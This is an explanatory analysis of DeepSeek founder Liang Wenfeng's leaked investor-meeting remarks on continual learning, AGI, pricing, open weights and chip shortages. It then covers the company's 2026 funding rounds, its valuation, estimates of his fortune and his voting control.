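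When asked why continual learning should come before general intelligence, Liang said continual learning would greatly speed up DeepSeek's own research. He said today's agents are limited because they cannot learn, and that building general intelligence by hand would be "tiring and bitter", requiring a great deal of data and labour for a poor return. This passage may contain another transcription error, because earlier in the meeting he had put continual learning before *embodied* intelligence and used almost the same words about the labour of building robots first. If he meant robots here as well, his order is consistent, with continual learning leading to AGI and AGI then building the robots. If the text is correct, he treats general intelligence as a separate and fairly easy step after continual learning, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that a model able to learn can already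 do everything people can.

In *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, a long commentary on a personal blog, Wu doubts that the third step would lead to the fourth. A model that remembers its experience may still be unable to ask a worthwhile research question or tell whether an experiment was a fair test. It could also learn something wrong from a mistaken or malicious user and keep repeating it. Wu argues that continual learning may be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. Liang offered no argument against this in the meeting. His example of the new employee shows that current AI does not learn on the job, but not that this is the only ability it lacks.

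### Gradual but accelerating

Liang called the point at which models improve themselves a "singularity", then said it was not really one. He expected a long, continuous change. When an investor asked whether this meant AGI would arrive without a threshold, he replied, in The Low Down's translation, "It has no critical point, but it is non-linear."

The two halves of that answer are compatible. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, and each version cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth. The next four versions take 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 and 4.9 months. There is no sudden jump between versions, but the fifth takes less than half as long as the first. Liang said DeepSeek already worked with this in mind. Its next model was meant to be useful to its own staff first and outside users second, because he considered this the fastest route to AGI.

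Wu points out that a lack of chips could stop the acceleration. If AI proposes ten times as many experiments but the laboratory has no additional chips to run them on, research has to wait. This objection is especially serious for DeepSeek, since Liang described chips as its main shortage.

Liang gave no date for AGI when investors asked in 2026, though in 2024 he had suggested two, five or ten years. He said Chinese models might match foreign ones within a year or two, perhaps even in 2026, but that this would not be AGI because the models would still be unable to learn.

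### What DeepSeek leaves out

Liang said DeepSeek would not pursue video generation, although he called it a good business. He thought it had no bearing on how intelligent a model can become, and noted that small companies that rushed into it after OpenAI's Sora had later dropped it. He said DeepSeek would take up a technology only if it was on the path to AGI.

He also ranked world models low. These systems predict how a scene or environment will change, such as which way a cup will fall when pushed. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says he called them "irrelevant" to higher levels of intelligence. In the more cautious Chinese text, he said they had little to do with the limits of intelligence at the present stage, that the term was vague, and that other companies might reasonably judge differently.

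In 2024, multimodality was one of DeepSeek's three main lines of research, and Liang thought AGI might need contact with the real world. By 2026 he called multimodality a component, like search, which later versions of V4 would include because users want it. He now placed contact with the physical world last among the steps to AGI. He was betting more heavily on language and saw no sign that larger language models were reaching a ceiling. He told investors that when people in Silicon Valley say scaling is over, they are talking about Silicon Valley. DeepSeek chose the size of its models based on what it could afford to train.

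### Restraint as a strategy

The word Liang used most to explain DeepSeek's business was "restraint" (克制), which Feng (2026), in the *South China Morning Post*, also took as the main theme of the leak. Liang argued that AI might one day account for 10% of the world's economic output, and that nobody would be allowed to keep a market of that size. A company that aimed to take 5% of world output would lose to one that offered the same service for 1%, which would lose to one content with 0.1%, until the share was too small for a company to survive on. He concluded that DeepSeek should limit what it takes and put its effort into raising the chance of building AGI at all.

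Releasing models openly is part of this restraint. Liang said it pleases staff, helps society and costs DeepSeek nothing. He contrasted DeepSeek with its Chinese rival Zhipu, which he thought had opened its models reluctantly. His argument about market size is new. In 2024 he had argued that secrecy gives only a temporary lead and that publishing attracts engineers.

His promise about future models was slightly weaker than before. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek's strongest model will "probably" (可能) be open too, because he sees no clear benefit in closing it. The summary by 虎嗅网 omits "probably". Fan and Li report separately that Liang pledged in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open-source models, so the leaked transcript is not the only evidence of his general commitment.

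The argument about market share holds only if customers can switch easily between similar products. A company with a long technical lead could charge more without losing customers. Liang dismissed this possibility, predicting that leads would be short, including Anthropic's in coding, and that the lasting differences between companies would be cost, time and user experience.

### How a free model earns money

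DeepSeek's weights are free, but most customers don't want to run such a large model themselves. They pay to use the copy DeepSeek runs, through an API that connects their programs to DeepSeek's. ChinaTalk reasons that DeepSeek's business income must come from this service, since the licence lets companies install the models without paying.

Liang said DeepSeek set its API prices so that a newly bought batch of machines would pay for itself in ten months, which he described as a sixfold profit. The figure makes sense if the machines last five years, because 60 months of income would be six times the purchase price. Subtracting the purchase price leaves a profit of five times that price, before electricity and staff costs. If the machines lasted three years, the income would be only 3.6 times the price.

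An analysis that DeepSeek published in February 2025 gives a similar ratio for R1. It used this formula:

*margin* = (*theoretical daily income* − *daily cost*) / *daily cost*

The daily income was $562,027 and the margin 545%, which implies a daily cost of about $87,100. That income is what DeepSeek would have received if it had charged R1's full price for all the text its models processed. ChinaTalk writes that R1's API "earned" this amount, but actual earnings were lower, since the chat app is free. The 545% is profit divided by cost. Accountants usually divide profit by income, which gives a margin of about 85%. Neither percentage includes research costs. The analysis does support one part of Liang's case, that running an efficient model at a low price can bring in about six times what the computing costs.

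Liang said other companies don't take this business because they cannot run the model as cheaply. At DeepSeek's prices, he said, a third party that hosts the same model makes no money. If DeepSeek tried to earn a hundredfold profit, a host with twenty times its costs could undercut it. By the same reasoning, a sixfold return protects DeepSeek only from hosts whose costs are more than six times its own. Liang put the costs of Alibaba or Tencent at "several times" DeepSeek's. If that means three times, they could charge a third less than DeepSeek and still make a profit.

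He also said that demand hardly responds to price at this level, so doubling the price would nearly double DeepSeek's income. He presented not doing so as restraint, and told investors that staff had cheered in the company chat when he cut one model's price to a quarter. But his target of a return of six times the cost of the machines is modest only compared with what he thought he could charge. One participant said during the meeting that the return was too high, and Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices.

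### Chips and the American lead

Liang attributed almost every difference between Chinese and American AI to computing power, including the difference in talent, because researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments and learn less. The transcript contains these figures:

| Quantity | Liang's figure |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chips in May 2026 | about 20,000, counted as Nvidia H-series |
| Parameters the largest American model uses per token | about 800 billion |
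| The same for the largest Chinese models | tens of billions |
| Chips needed to train a model of the American size | 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s |
| Huawei 950s allocated to DeepSeek | 16,000 |

The full text and the longer summary at 虎嗅网 give the 20,000 chips as DeepSeek's own, but the short description attached to the site's copy mistakenly gives the figure as the total for China. Most of these chips had arrived in the previous month or two. The figure of 800 billion is Liang's estimate, since the leading American companies do not publish the size of their models. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even with all 50 billion yuan from its funding round. In the same meeting he said that money was "definitely not a problem" and that the only thing DeepSeek could not do without was a stable team.

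Liang gave several estimates of the American lead, the lowest being 6 to 12 months and the highest two years. He summed up DeepSeek's achievement as trailing by one to two years with one-twentieth of the computing power. He wanted to narrow the gap to six months or three, using a larger share of the computing power. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind.

How impressive one-twentieth is depends on the delay, and Liang's range includes both one year and two. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a laboratory two years behind needs only one-sixteenth of the computing power by waiting, so one-twentieth is little better than the trend. A laboratory one year behind would need a quarter, so one-twentieth would make DeepSeek five times as efficient as expected.

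Liang was optimistic about software for Huawei's chips but cautious about their supply. Nvidia's advantage rests partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to control its chips. Liang said DeepSeek was rewriting its programs in TileLang, a simpler language that could also run on Huawei's chips, with a loss of only 1 to 2% in speed. He expected this to settle doubts about Chinese chips within a year. He said four Huawei 950s do the work of one Nvidia GB300 and arrive two years later. DeepSeek's 16,000 would therefore match about 4,000 of Nvidia's, enough to train its current generation of models but not the next. He expected Huawei's output to remain too small for about three years.

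In the transcript, Liang also says that DeepSeek needs Huawei's chips less than the big internet companies do because DeepSeek can buy "some noncompliant chips", a remark ChinaTalk calls revealing. If accurate, the remark bears on the American charge that DeepSeek has used restricted hardware. But he doesn't say which chips or whose rules he means, and a single phrase in an unconfirmed, machine-made transcript is weak evidence.

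DeepSeek was short of labelled data as well as chips. Liang said half of its core researchers were labelling data, which means writing or checking the high-quality examples that models learn from. Expert labelling costs as much in China as in the United States. He gave conflicting explanations for the shortage. In one answer he said DeepSeek lacked the capital to label as much as American companies do, and in another he said the bottleneck was time, because Chinese laboratories had started seriously only six months earlier. He expected the problem to ease within a year. The amount of skilled labour involved helps explain why he wants models that learn for themselves.

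### The dangers of AGI

ChinaTalk observes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. The closest topic was a question about hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false. Liang treated it as a product fault that was not a priority. He described AI that could replace employees and build its own successors, but he did not discuss who would control it or what might go wrong, and no investor in the transcript asked.

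ChinaTalk suggests that Liang may worry less than others about the consequences of a race to AGI, and adds that a lab that is behind has reason to hope the race is far from over. His silence on the risks is weak evidence for this, because he was raising money and answering investors' questions, and people in that position rarely volunteer reasons for alarm. Nor does it show that he has no view on the risks or that DeepSeek does no work on them. But he was able to present a plan for self-improving AI to investors without either side treating safety as part of it. He also talked about overtime, management theory and the shortage of airline pilots in the same meeting.

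The filter on DeepSeek's own service and the weak safeguards that CAISI found in its models concern the misuse of present AI. Liang's plans raise a harder problem, because nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. He told investors that DeepSeek would probably release its strongest model and that it hoped to build one able to develop its own successors, but he did not say whether he would release that one too.

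## Outside money and the estimates of Liang's fortune, 2025 to 2026

Two weeks after the market fall of January 2025, seven start-up founders and AI experts gave Bloomberg estimates of DeepSeek's value that ranged from about $1 billion to more than $150 billion. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Propels Founder Toward Ranks of World's Richest* (2025) put the middle of the range at $2 billion to $30 billion. Liang owned 84% of the company, so even the middle estimates valued his stake anywhere from $1.7 billion to $25 billion.

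No outsider had yet bought a share in DeepSeek, so it had no market price. Analysts usually value an unlisted company by comparing it with similar ones, for example by multiplying its revenue by the ratio of value to revenue at a listed rival. But DeepSeek did not publish its revenue, and comparable companies were hard to find because it gave away its main product. Estimates depended mostly on whether the analyst saw DeepSeek as a research group with little income or as a rival to OpenAI.

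Hurun, a Chinese firm that ranks fortunes, estimated Liang's at $4.5 billion in March 2025, placing him 790th in the world, according to SHINE's *Latest wealth ranking reflects the power of AI*. Forbes estimated his fortune at $1 billion that July. Later in the year, Forbes' *AI Wunderkind DeepSeek's Founder Debuts On China's 100 Richest List* (2025) put it at $11.5 billion and valued DeepSeek at $15 billion. DeepSeek had still taken no outside money, so most of the increase probably came from a new assumption at Forbes.

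BestBrokers, a financial research firm, compared the low July 2025 figure with Forbes's July 2026 estimate of $39.5 billion and found that Liang's fortune had grown by 3,850%, faster than any other billionaire's, according to 钛媒体's *梁文锋财富飙升至近400亿美元，跻身全球富豪榜前50名* (2026). Measured from $11.5 billion, the increase is about 240%.

### The June 2026 round

In April 2026, Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* reported that DeepSeek was seeking at least $300 million at a valuation of over $10 billion. In June it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, attribute the fundraising to Anthropic's Mythos model.

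Reports of DeepSeek's valuation differ. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*, by Jiang and Chen, cites one unnamed source for a post-money valuation (the company's value including the new investment) of about 400 billion yuan. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) gives more than 350 billion yuan, based on a regulatory filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had invested indirectly. The filing is better evidence because a listed company risks punishment for a false disclosure.

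Liang was the largest investor, putting in around 20 billion yuan. There had earlier been speculation that a state semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, would lead the round. As Jiang and Chen explain, by leading it himself, Liang ensured that he would still set DeepSeek's direction.

Their source said the 20 billion came out of Liang's own pocket, but the report does not trace it further. High-Flyer is the obvious origin. Aigazine put the fund's 2025 return at 57%. At the usual fund fees, a manager with 60 billion yuan and a 57% gain would collect about 7.4 billion. Liang's 55% of that would be about 4.1 billion before costs and tax, so he would need almost five such years to earn 20 billion from fees alone. He may also have had savings invested in the funds, or borrowed. But by July 2026, eight of High-Flyer's nine products had lost money for the year, according to 凤凰网's *暴涨3850%，梁文锋财富增速全球第一，新富豪们都在拼技术*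 (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

### Shares without votes

The commercial investors put money into DeepSeek through a limited partnership, which Liang manages and which owns the shares. They are entitled to their part of the shares' value, but Liang casts the votes. They also agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange sooner. China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the National AI fund), a state investor, instead invested about 1 billion yuan directly and kept its vote.

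Before the round, Liang raised his direct stake in DeepSeek from 1% to 34% by paying 5 million yuan into its registered capital in April. Registered capital is a nominal sum that determines how ownership is divided but not what a company is worth. Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* calls this a veto stake because Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for the most important decisions. Liang held most of the remaining shares through a partnership in Ningbo.

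Most of the published figures for his total stake fit a single sequence, although they look inconsistent. Yicai Global gave 84.3% as his stake after the April payment, but that was probably his stake before it, since 蕃新聞's *DeepSeek梁文鋒身價超越OpenAI創辦人！360億美元登全球AI首富* (2026) reports that Bloomberg started from 89.5%. The table shows Liang's part of the registered capital, reconstructed from the percentages and the company's filings.

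| 2026 | Registered capital, million yuan | Liang's part, million yuan | Liang's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April payment | 10.00 | 8.43 | 84.3% |
| After the April payment | 15.00 | 13.43 | 89.5% |
| After the first round | 16.45 | 13.43 | 81.6% |
| After the second round | 19.92 | 13.43 | 67.4% |

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), which traced Chinese company filings in August, also found 81.6%. Bloomberg's estimate for the same period was about 78%. Bloomberg may have treated the whole 50 billion yuan as outside money, although 20 billion of it was Liang's. An outside investment of 50 billion in a company worth 400 billion would reduce a stake of 89.5% to 78%.

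The table also shows that Liang's part of the registered capital did not grow in June. The new capital was about 8.8% of the total, close to what the outsiders' 30 billion yuan would buy at a valuation of 350 billion. One explanation is that Liang's 20 billion paid for the shares he received cheaply in April.

### The second round and the state's money

DeepSeek was already planning to raise another 50 billion yuan when the transcript of Liang's May meeting with investors spread online. On 25 July, Fan and Li reported that the company had told prospective investors verbally that it was suspending the deal. By mid-August the round had restarted at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the new money, according to 凤凰网.

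DeepSeek then doubled its target. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported the details, which 智东西, a Chinese technology site, summarised on 30 October. Two people familiar with the matter said rising chip prices were one reason. Over the four months of the round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose in China from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most countries. Spent entirely on such servers, the round would buy about 56,000 chips at the old price and 44,000 at the new one. DeepSeek also wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended. Shares in its listed rivals MiniMax and Zhipu had fallen sharply, partly because early investors sold when their lock-ups expired.

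The reported total was 105.5 billion yuan, at a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed either figure.

| Investor | First round, billion yuan | Second round, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 | none reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL (a battery maker) and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith (a venture capital firm) | 3 | 7.5 |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
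| China Mobile | none reported | about 8 |
| Citic Securities | none reported | about 8 |
| **Whole round, including others** | **about 51** | **105.5** |

State-linked investors supplied about 2% of the money raised in the first round and 27% in the second. They included the National AI fund, two telecoms operators (China Mobile and China Telecom), two investment banks (CICC and Citic Securities) and the insurer China Life. The second round's investors received about 17% of DeepSeek, so the state-linked investors' 27% of the round bought them less than 5% of the company. With their small stake from June, they hold about 5%. Their total stake would be higher if the 27% excludes the state-owned chipmaker SMIC, which also invested.

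Most of these investors got no votes. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that the second round used the same structure as the first. Thirty-one partners joined the partnership Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. A company 99% owned by Liang kept 0.0001% of Hangzhou Chengyan. That share is enough to control the partnership if his company is the general partner, because a general partner runs a limited partnership regardless of how much it invested.

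The National AI fund probably bought its shares directly again. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts Tencent's contribution at about 9.6%. If that is Tencent's share of the partnership, its 10 billion yuan implies a partnership total of about 104 billion. That is roughly 1 billion less than the whole round, which matches the 1 billion the fund invested. The fund's two purchases together would give it about 0.4% of DeepSeek's shares and votes.

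### How to estimate a fortune of $55 billion

Estimates of Liang's wealth rose with each funding round. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world's richest creator of AI models* (2026) reports Bloomberg's July estimates, and Hindustan Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's wealth hits $55 billion after fresh funding* (2026) reports the November estimate. Hurun's October list ranked him seventh in China, according to Liu's *AI fuels Chinese tech executives' climb in wealth rankings* (2026).

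| Date | Estimate by | Liang's fortune | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Hurun | $4.5 billion | SHINE |
| July 2025 | Forbes | $1 billion | 钛媒体 |
| Late 2025 | Forbes | $11.5 billion | Forbes |
| Until July 2026 | Bloomberg | $16.7 billion | The Straits Times |
| Mid-July 2026 | Bloomberg | $36 billion | The Straits Times |
| 27 July 2026 | Forbes | $39.5 billion | 钛媒体 |
| October 2026 | Hurun | 280 billion yuan (about $42 billion) | Liu |
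| November 2026 | Bloomberg | $55 billion | Hindustan Times |

Two multiplications come close to Bloomberg's latest figure. They are a reconstruction, not Bloomberg's published method:

- *stake after the round* = 78% × (1 − 0.173) = 64.5%
- *value of the stake* = 64.5% × $86 billion = $55.5 billion

But Faisal (2026), retelling Bloomberg's findings in *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Is Now Worth $55 Billion*, gives the registry stake of 67.4%, which would be worth $58 billion. Bloomberg may therefore have used the higher stake and subtracted something. Its July estimate was also about $3 billion below $39 billion, the value of a 78% stake at a $50 billion valuation. Liang put about $3 billion into the June round, so Bloomberg could be deducting that money from his other assets.

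The valuation is uncertain too. Yicai Global converts 615.5 billion yuan to $91.7 billion, well above Bloomberg's $86 billion. The gap probably comes from rounding. Bloomberg put the funding round at "roughly" 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion, and dividing that by 17.3% gives about $87 billion. The same calculation with the reported 105.5 billion yuan gives $91 billion. At a valuation of $91.7 billion, Liang's stake in the registry would be worth about $62 billion.

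Hurun's lower figure is consistent with these. It equals 80% of 350 billion yuan, so it probably reflects the June price rather than the second round's. Bloomberg's old figure of $16.7 billion is harder to explain, because it exceeds the $10 billion valuation of the whole company reported in April. It fits better with the valuation of up to $20 billion that Digitimes reported that month.

All these calculations apply the price of a small, restricted holding to Liang's much larger one. Buyers accepted non-voting shares that they could not sell for years, so they might have paid more for ordinary shares. Some, such as Tencent or China Mobile, may also have paid extra because they wanted a business relationship with DeepSeek. Liang could not sell two-thirds of the company at near that price without making investors wonder why he was leaving. The $55 billion estimate is therefore a fair measure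 of his wealth on paper, but does not reliably show how much he could spend.

Bloomberg's claim that he is the richest creator of AI models also depends on a narrow comparison. It counts only founders of companies whose main business is AI models and that earn most of their revenue from them. As The Straits Times notes, this excludes Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Larry Page, whose companies also build leading models. It also excludes Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, whom Hurun ranked first in China with 670 billion yuan. Liang leads the group because he kept so much of his company. Faisal gives $25.5 billion for Greg Brockman of OpenAI and $21.6 billion for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, although both their companies are worth far more than DeepSeek.

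### Revenue and the planned listing

Yang and colleagues reported in June that DeepSeek's annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a full year, had reached at least $400 million. If $400 million is right, investors in June valued DeepSeek at about 125 times its yearly revenue because they were paying for what it might become. Its losses are less clear, because DeepSeek does not publish accounts and Liang's sixfold return covers only the machines that serve customers.

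A listing would require audited accounts and give the shares a public price. Yang and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was considering a Shanghai offering in 2027. In November, 郑 cited a National Business Daily report, based on a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies. Citic Securities is also one of DeepSeek's largest outside investors, so it would profit from a high price both as adviser and as shareholder.

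### Who can overrule Liang

On paper, no investor can stop Liang from cutting prices or giving away a model that could have earned billions. 凤凰网 put his voting power at nearly 100% after the first round, and the second round's partnership also gives its investors no vote. Even without the partnerships, his 67.4% would be just enough to pass decisions that need two-thirds. Investors also knew from the May meeting that he would put AGI first.

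Outside investors might still influence Liang if DeepSeek needs more money. He already thought 50 billion yuan was too little for a model as large as the biggest American ones, and chips have since become more expensive. A third round would give new investors a chance to ask for better terms. But demand for the second round, whose target doubled while it still offered no voting rights, suggests that Liang would not have to agree.

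The argument that the state limits Liang is stronger, but it doesn't depend on the state's shares. The Straits Times describes state and corporate investment in DeepSeek as the company's transition into "a critical national asset", but state-linked investors own only about 5%, and almost none of that stake carries votes. The reported travel limits on DeepSeek's staff date from March 2025, fifteen months before the National AI fund invested. DeepSeek also needs approval from the Shanghai exchange and the securities regulator to list. Regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale in 2020 even though Jack Ma had voting control of the company.

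State shareholders could still have informal influence. China Mobile and China Telecom both own part of DeepSeek and use its models. Having them as shareholders would make it harder for Liang to move research abroad or defy an official request. The Big Fund did not invest in the first round, perhaps because Liang wanted to limit the state's involvement, or because Beijing saw no need to buy influence it already had.
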